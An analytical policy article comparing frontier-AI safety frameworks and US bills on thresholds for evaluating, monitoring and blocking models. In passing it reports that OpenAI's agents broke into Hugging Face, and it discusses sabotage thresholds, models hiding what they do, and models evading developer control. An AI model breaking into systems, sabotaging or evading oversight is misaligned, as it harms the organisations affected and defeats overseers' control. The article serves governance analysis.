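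The decision to test is more general. The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and any agent that substantially advances the state of the art, even if only employees will use it. A system doesn't need any particular skill in biology or hacking to be covered. The framework gives no figure like the doubling in the 2023 version, so OpenAI has to judge what counts as a frontier model or a substantial advance.

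The 2023 version provided more broadly for unlisted dangers than the 2025 version. In 2023, OpenAI called its list "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised to search continuously for "unknown unknowns", using new research and observed misuse. In 2025, it promised to review the tracked categories periodically or when it learned something significant. Both versions let OpenAI add dangers to the list, but neither set safeguards for dangers OpenAI had not yet named.

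### Monitoring every model at Sol's level

In August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI began requiring monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models "of Sol capability or higher", a reference to GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a general-capability trigger because it applies regardless of how a model scores in biology or hacking. OpenAI had previously focused on monitoring frontier training runs and internal deployments, and had left some other work with tools unmonitored.

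A domain trigger extends the rule to every use of Astra with tools, not just training and evaluations, because of that model's cyber level. OpenAI also applied its strictest security controls to Astra, to models built for cyber work and to all other cyber-related work. The August rules would treat four cases like this:

| Case | Monitoring under the new rule | Strictest security controls |
|---|---|---|
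| A Sol-level model learns to use office software | Yes | No |
| An employee uses that model with tools after training | No | No |
| An employee uses Astra with tools | Yes | Yes |
| A small model, below Sol's level, trains to hack | No | Yes |

In the last case, the general trigger misses a small specialist, but the security rule catches it because of the work it is doing.

Monitoring every model would be expensive. OpenAI estimates that the system adds about 20% to the inference compute it monitors, so monitoring $10 million of inference would cost another $2 million. The Sol threshold saves that money on weaker models. But OpenAI doesn't explain how it compares a new model with Sol. A benchmark average and a perplexity score could rank the two differently, particularly if one was trained with much more reinforcement learning.

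The company presented these rules as a first step toward an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. The trigger would again be general, but it would prevent a run from continuing without the documentation rather than only start a test.

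By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from one stage of development to the next. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes research in isolated environments, then internal deployment with alignment tests and close monitoring, then release with protections against misuse. The November rules also require monitoring of all internal deployments that use tools, which closes the gap in the second row of the table.

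OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement for the 2025 framework. In September it was still working on a framework to set down the new practices. It was still using the old levels in November, when it rated its hacking model GPT-6 Cyber as Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

### OpenAI's framework for regulators

In May 2026, OpenAI added a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice. It covers the models those rules cover, so its scope depends on their compute thresholds, while the scope of the Preparedness Framework does not. A model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP would normally fall outside the Frontier Governance Framework but could still reach the High level for biology under the Preparedness Framework.

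The legal framework also covers much smaller harms than the thousands of casualties the Preparedness Framework focuses on. It includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, such as a cyberattack that kills 200 hospital patients.

For cyberattack, the top tier in the legal framework uses the same test as the Critical level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, so that tier mostly relabels an existing threshold. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework a year earlier, but the EU Code brought back a version of it as harmful manipulation. The Code calls for tiers for each of its four risks, yet the published legal framework has none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

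OpenAI also uses general checks to decide when to reassess its models. It may run lighter tests when it updates a model or has reason to think the risk has changed. Every six months, it considers whether to update its report on its most capable models. It doesn't need to update the report if a model's capabilities haven't materially changed, or if a more capable model is due within a month.

### What replaced Anthropic's fourfold rule

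Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 2026, has four capability thresholds. Two of them, CB-1 and CB-2, cover chemical and biological weapons. The third covers AI systems that could commit sabotage inside an important organisation, and the fourth covers automated research. None covers cyberattacks, so no threshold required the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview.

A system reaches the sabotage threshold if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has at least a moderate ability to pursue goals and hide what it is doing. None of these conditions is tied to a subject like biology or hacking. The threshold depends partly on what the company lets the model do, so the same model could be below it when answering customers' questions and above it when helping to train its own successor.

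In place of the fourfold rule, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each covers all its released models, and any internal model that could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those in earlier reports. Between reports, either of two events requires a separate analysis:

- Anthropic releases a model that is significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public.
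- It determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those models. It then has 30 days to publish.

If Anthropic publishes a report on March 1 and releases a much stronger model on April 10, the analysis is due with the release. If the new model is only slightly stronger, the analysis can wait for the next report, due by September 1. For an internal model, Anthropic has 30 days from its own finding to publish the analysis, so taking longer to reach that finding delays publication.

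The new rule is more flexible than the old one but harder to check. "Significantly more capable" has no numerical threshold, and the baseline for comparison rises with each published analysis. If five releases in a row each have 1.4 times the effective compute of the last, effective compute rises 5.4-fold in total. The old rule would have required a full assessment by the fifth release. Under the new one, each step might be too small to count as significant, leaving the accumulated change to be identified in the regular report.

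Crossing a threshold also has less definite consequences than before. Earlier versions listed the controls each level required. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it doesn't promise to follow the recommendations if other companies don't. It does commit to delaying development if it has a "highly capable" model, no competitor is close, and it can't make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It would also delay if competitors at that level had strong protections and its own were weaker.

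For unlisted risks, Anthropic has to explain in each report how it decided which catastrophic threats to assess. This would let readers see that it had considered a new danger and left it out. The rule doesn't require anyone to look for unknown dangers.

### Early warnings at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. The third version, from September 2025, covers weapons, cyberattack, harmful manipulation and AI research, and takes a more exploratory approach to misalignment. Evaluators run early-warning tests with an alert threshold below the critical level, so that the company has time to respond before a model becomes dangerous. These thresholds serve the same purpose as Anthropic's old buffer, but give a separate warning for each danger.

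Like Anthropic, the company has replaced a numerical rule, in this case the sixfold rule, with a judgement about general progress. It assesses a new frontier model before its first release, and assesses a later version if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.

Under Meta's February 2025 framework, a model reached the critical level only if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic plan, a condition missing from most capability thresholds. If a rival had already released a model that could help just as much, Meta's model might not qualify, even though its capabilities would be unchanged.

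### Automated research, a field that stands for all the others

A threshold for automated AI research is partly a domain-specific trigger and partly a general one. AI research is a field with its own tests, like virology, but a model that could do it well might speed up progress in every other field. Anthropic says it concentrates on AI research before other kinds, such as energy or weapons development, because faster AI research could make all the other threats on its list develop very quickly, and because AI research is easier to assess.

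The definition has been hard to settle. In February, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) put the threshold at a model that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Under version 3.4, Anthropic considers it met in either of two situations:

- Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.
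- AI capabilities overall are improving, or look set to improve, twice as fast as they otherwise would and twice as fast as in any earlier sustained period. The automation of research must also be a plausible main cause, and the trend must point to still faster progress.

The first is a domain test because it measures whether models can do a particular job. The second involves measuring general capability and then looking for the cause. In Anthropic's example of a doubling, effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, through threefold growth in computation and threefold gains in algorithms. At twice that pace, two years' growth happens in one, which is an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

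The July revision added that a steady pace doesn't count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. In the same example, suppose a chip shortage stops computation from growing, while automated researchers double the pace of algorithmic progress, from threefold to ninefold a year. Overall growth is still ninefold, so the second test isn't met. Anthropic reasons that such a trend may continue rather than accelerate. That is sensible if the aim is to detect runaway progress, but a company could depend on AI for much of its research without meeting this test. Only the first test would then apply, and it requires the models to be able to replace everyone.

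OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement requires faster progress. A model reaches it by causing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. If the pace lasted a year, Anthropic's ninefold growth would become about 59,000-fold. Like the second of Anthropic's tests, this one may be met only after progress has accelerated. OpenAI calls it a lagging indicator and pairs it with an earlier sign, an AI agent that does research better than people can.

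At Anthropic, the research threshold also triggers duties unrelated to research. It defines which models are "highly capable" and therefore subject to the commitments on delay. A risk report must undergo outside review if it covers such a model and its public version omits so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request a review at any time.

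### The frameworks compared

| Framework | What starts an evaluation | What starts a safeguard | What covers unlisted risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Effective compute more than doubles, or a major algorithmic breakthrough | A higher grade in any of four risks | A continuous search for unknown risks |
| OpenAI, 2025, with the August 2026 rules | A frontier release, or an agent that substantially advances the state of the art | High or Critical level in one field; for monitoring, general capability at Sol's level | Research categories, and monitoring of work with tools |
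| OpenAI, for regulators | Release of a model the laws cover, an update, or signs of changed risk | A risk tier, judged with other evidence | A broad definition of severe harm |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Effective compute rises fourfold, or six months of post-training | A threshold in one field | No fixed list of tests, partly so as not to miss new risks |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | A report every three to six months, a significantly more capable release, or a riskier internal model | Any of four thresholds, one based on reliance and access | Published criteria for choosing threats |
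| Google DeepMind, 2025 | A new frontier model, or a materially better version | A critical capability level, with an earlier alert | Exploratory work on misalignment |

### Companies that draw and redraw their own lines

A company that writes its own thresholds can move them when a model gets close. Anthropic reworded CB-2 shortly before judging that Mythos 5 fell below it, and revised the automated-research threshold twice between February and July. The Decoder reported that the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. With such a provision, one careless developer could give others a reason to loosen their own requirements.

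Some revisions have tightened the thresholds and others have loosened them. In 2023, OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity required working exploits for unknown flaws "across all software projects". The 2025 wording requires them only for "many" critical systems, and Astra might not have qualified under the old wording. The threshold for AI research became looser. OpenAI's 2023 example of a Critical ability was a model that found and validated a twofold efficiency gain by itself, which is much less than the fivefold increase in the pace of progress now required. These changes are better evidence that the thresholds are unstable than that companies always loosen them.

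The companies reply that fixed rules would be worse. OpenAI says it will keep updating its framework as it learns. Anthropic argues that lists of required controls proved too rigid, and that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic's board must approve changes to its framework, and the company publishes a log of them. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, though not whether its conclusions were right. Anthropic also concedes part of the criticism, as it thinks third parties should ultimately determine which developers have to argue that their systems are safe, and whether the arguments are good enough.

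In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce to let them examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that Apollo's team of six will spend four months looking for signs that models could secretly work against their developers. He welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September.

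These assessments examine whether OpenAI's safeguards work, not where it sets its thresholds. An assessor could find that OpenAI does an excellent job of monitoring Sol-level models while a dangerous model just below that level goes unmonitored. OpenAI would still decide whether to lower the threshold.

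## US laws and bills that combine company size with listed harms

Anthropic and OpenAI can change the thresholds in their own frameworks, but not those in a statute. US lawmakers have mostly used training compute and money to decide which developers a law covers, and a list of catastrophic harms to decide what those developers must assess. Some federal proposals also use such harms to limit when the government may stop a model.

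### SB 1047 and Newsom's veto

California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, in August 2024. It mainly covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, be able to shut a model down completely, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from crimes a model committed with little human oversight. Other harms of similar severity also counted.

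As chips improved, requiring models to meet both a compute threshold and a cost threshold would have raised the amount of compute needed to qualify. At the prices Heim and Koessler assume, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. If that amount doubles every 2.1 years, $100 million would buy about 2.9 × 10^26 operations after one doubling, and a model trained with less would cost too little to qualify.

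Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model.

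The first objection, about false negatives, is sound. A specialist hacking model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations would have been far below SB 1047's threshold. The second objection is about false positives, but looking at where people use a model is a poor way to address the dangers the bill covered, because someone building a weapon won't register the project as a high-risk use.

### SB 53 and its definition of catastrophe

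Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. It differs from the vetoed bill mainly in requiring developers to disclose what they do about catastrophic risk without requiring them to reduce the risk to any particular level, and in giving the state no power to block a release.

The law took effect on January 1, 2026. Any developer above the compute threshold must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must also publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state summaries of its assessments of risks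 from internal use. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.005% of annual revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue. The EU could fine the same company 3% of its annual revenue.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by the size of the harm and by its cause. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have materially contributed in one of three ways:

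- It gave expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carried out a cyberattack or did something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evaded the control of its developer or user.

Some invented events show what this definition includes.

| Event | Does it count? | Reason |
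|---|---|---|
| A model gives expert help with a virus that kills 500 people | Yes | Listed weapon, more than 50 deaths |
| An unsupervised agent steals $2 billion in one fraud | Yes | Unsupervised theft above $1 billion |
| Gangs use a model to write scam messages that cost a million people $2,000 each | No | People direct the fraud, and the losses come from many incidents |
| An unsupervised agent's attack on a hospital kills 40 people and injures nobody else | No | Too few victims |
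| A hacker follows a model's advice step by step and 60 patients die | Probably not | A person directed the attack |

The last row shows a surprising gap. Expert advice is enough to bring a model under the weapons clause, but the cyberattack clause requires the model to act without meaningful human oversight. The definition therefore fits an autonomous agent better than a model that advises a human hacker, although skilled advice could do as much damage.

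The effectiveness of a disclosure law also depends on how candidly developers write. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and worries that companies will submit one document to satisfy the law and use another for real decisions.

### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and amendments in 2026 brought it closely in line with California's SB 53. Like SB 53, it covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and applies its main duties only to those with more than $500 million in revenue. These larger developers must publish safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee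 them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. WXXI News reported in October 2026 that developers had to register from November. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Illinois followed with SB 315. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dates it to early 2026 and groups it with the California and New York laws as transparency legislation that Anthropic helped to pass. He explains that the company preferred transparency at first because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take, and rules written too early might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He thinks Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability ended that early period, and that frontier models now need mandatory testing, as aircraft do.

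### Anthropic's June framework

Anthropic published its own proposal for such rules in June 2026. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary with the same title as Amodei's essay, states the trigger as two conditions that a developer must meet together:

training compute > 10^25 FLOP, and (AI revenue > $500 million or AI research spending > $1 billion)

Anthropic's proposed compute threshold is a tenth of the one in California's SB 53, but its test of revenue or research spending would exclude most of the developers that the lower threshold would add. A start-up that trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, earns $30 million and spends $80 million on research would be exempt. A laboratory with the same model, no revenue and a $1.5 billion research budget would be covered, though it would not face SB 53's heavier duties even with a much larger model. Anthropic also counts only revenue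 from AI, so a supermarket chain's grocery sales would not count.

Covered developers would have to test for four listed risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. Unlike California's list, this one leaves out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and includes automated research, which does not necessarily harm anyone by itself.

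The four risks also trigger duties within the framework. A developer would have to publish a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, when it publicly releases a model that is materially more capable in one of the four areas than any it has released before. The same applies if it releases a comparable model with materially weaker safeguards. A model that was much better at mathematics but no better in the four areas would not need a new card, whereas SB 53 requires a report on every new frontier model.

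A government agency would review the coverage criteria at least once a year. Anthropic adds that dangerous models may eventually need less compute, so a capability threshold may make sense later, but it doesn't propose a test or a value for that threshold. Until the agency changed the criteria, a large developer's specialised model could fall outside them if it used less than 10^25 FLOP and the developer had no larger model.

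The framework offers several options for blocking models. Under one of them, the agency could act only if it found one of four violations:

1. The developer hasn't completed and published the required reports or evaluations.
2. The outside evaluator wasn't sufficiently qualified or disinterested.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access.
4. The developer's assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe in a listed category, even with safeguards running.

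The agency could not act on its own judgement of the risk. This protects developers from a hostile official, but it also prevents the agency from acting if both the developer and a competent evaluator miss a danger, which is more likely if they rely on the same tests.

### The October draft and the FRONTIER Act

In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had shown to lawmakers. The draft would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) gives cyberattacks and biological weapons as examples of qualifying risks.

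The draft's numbers match those in California's SB 53, which uses them to determine which risks a developer must assess. The draft would instead use them to determine when the government could stop a model. Setting the thresholds high deprives the public of some information under SB 53, but under the draft it could leave a dangerous model in use.

The word "imminent" makes the test even harder to meet. Suppose a model has a 2% chance each year of helping someone cause an epidemic that kills 10,000 people. The expected toll is 200 deaths a year, four times the draft's figure for a single event, but no official could identify an attack that was about to happen. By the time an official could, the attacker might already have the instructions, and blocking the model would be too late to keep them from the attacker.

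An Anthropic spokesperson defended the company's draft bill as containing "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on" (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, 2026). Safety advocates argued that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic agreed to revise it (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

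Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House. In *AI #179 Part 2*, thezvi, who had not yet read the full bill, describes it as a federal version of SB 53 and the RAISE Act with an added government power of emergency shutdown. The bill keeps their public frameworks, incident reports and definitions of catastrophic risk. A licensing scheme would apply in full only to companies with very large revenue and AI spending.

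An Under Secretary of Commerce would enforce the law, and the bill would permanently bar states from enforcing their own. thezvi worries most that if this official had no interest in enforcement, nobody else could step in. The bar on state laws also makes the choice of trigger more important, because if Congress set a threshold badly, California could no longer regulate the models it missed.

Some opponents fear that a regulator could lower the thresholds far enough to cover developers who publish their models openly. thezvi replies that no law can both deal with catastrophic risk and guarantee that anyone may publish any open model under all circumstances. He is right that these goals conflict, but Congress could still limit how far a regulator may move a threshold without a new vote.

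### Amodei's November proposals

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) outlines five principles for legislation. Developers would assess risks when they start training a frontier model, when they start using it internally, and when they release it. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and independent evaluators would work inside companies with access similar to an employee's. The other two principles would slow development.

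One proposal, described in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. An agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt. This is a general-capability trigger. A 90-day wait for every generation would allow at most about four generations a year, however fast the AI worked. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version.

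Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, thinks the proposed waits are too short. He said nothing in the plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today" (Common Dreams, 2026). Four generations a year could be much faster than the present pace if each were a large advance.

The last principle would let authorities block the training or deployment of a model that passes a capability threshold without matching safeguards. For example, a hypothetical rule could require a model that can attack defended networks by itself to have security strong enough to keep out a foreign intelligence service. A developer with only ordinary commercial security would have to stop training or deployment until it met that standard. The government would need to show that the safeguards were inadequate for the model's abilities, which is easier than proving that a disaster is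 imminent, and the developer could lift the block by strengthening them.

Diario TI reports that Amodei prefers this to a cap on compute, and that he would let a qualified agency set the thresholds and proposes no values himself. The agency's choices will decide whether the rule works as a general trigger or a domain-specific one. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubt that the rule can work. According to Common Dreams, they argue that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become, so official approval could make companies look respectable while they continue dangerously.

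Charlie Bullock of LawAI agrees with much of the essay but points out that the October draft is the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted, and that it did little of what Amodei now recommends. He predicts that the company will oppose strong legislation in practice.

### Sacks's objection to 10^25

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected the same day to a proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that leading models use about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times as much, so rules meant for the most advanced systems would also reach smaller companies. He argued that these companies can less easily afford compliance, which would give their richer rivals an advantage.

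His comparison is fair. The largest runs grow 4.6-fold a year, so a hundredfold gap is about three years of growth, which means 10^25 was a frontier figure in 2023. Used alone, a 10^25 test would cover many developers that are far from the frontier.

But the figure matches the compute threshold in Anthropic's June framework, which would apply only to developers that also have more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. The November essay would also spare smaller companies, according to Diario TI, and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes its scope as companies at or near the frontier. Sacks's objection would be strong against a bill that used only the compute threshold, but against the June version it applies mainly to mid-sized companies that are growing quickly. A developer with $100 million in AI revenue that doubles every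 year would pass $500 million in the third year, perhaps without training a leading model.

### The case against short lists, and for them

A short list of catastrophes leaves out most of the harm that AI does now. Scams, harassment and bad medical advice from chatbots can hurt millions of people without any single incident passing 50 casualties or $1 billion. Tech Times UK reports that critics said the October draft let technology companies dictate an acceptable body count. This criticism is fairest when applied to a rule that limits when the government may act, because the rule would not cover a model that could kill 40 people in one incident.

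Other laws can deal with many smaller harms if Congress leaves them in place. Amodei would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with the AI rules, and would let states go further in most areas. The October draft would have overridden some state laws, which makes its narrow list of harms harder to defend.

The main argument for listing harms is that it limits what officials can do with a powerful law. In his June essay, Amodei proposes restricting the power to block models to the four risks and adding protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Without such limits, an administration could call a model unsafe and hold it up because the developer had criticised the administration. A list also gives developers a basis for challenging a decision in court.

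The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced AI development until Congress passes comprehensive rules. Because the bill does not rely on a list of harms, it could cover dangers that nobody has identified. However, someone would have to decide when a model had surpassed humans, and models already do so in some fields but not in others.

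Listing harms also leaves room for that kind of judgement. "Loss of control" could mean an agent that copies itself to another company's servers or one that ignores an instruction to stop, and an official who wanted to block a model could choose the wider meaning. Anthropic's framework therefore adds other safeguards, including an option requiring the agency to go to court to block a model and a rule that it treat equally capable models alike.
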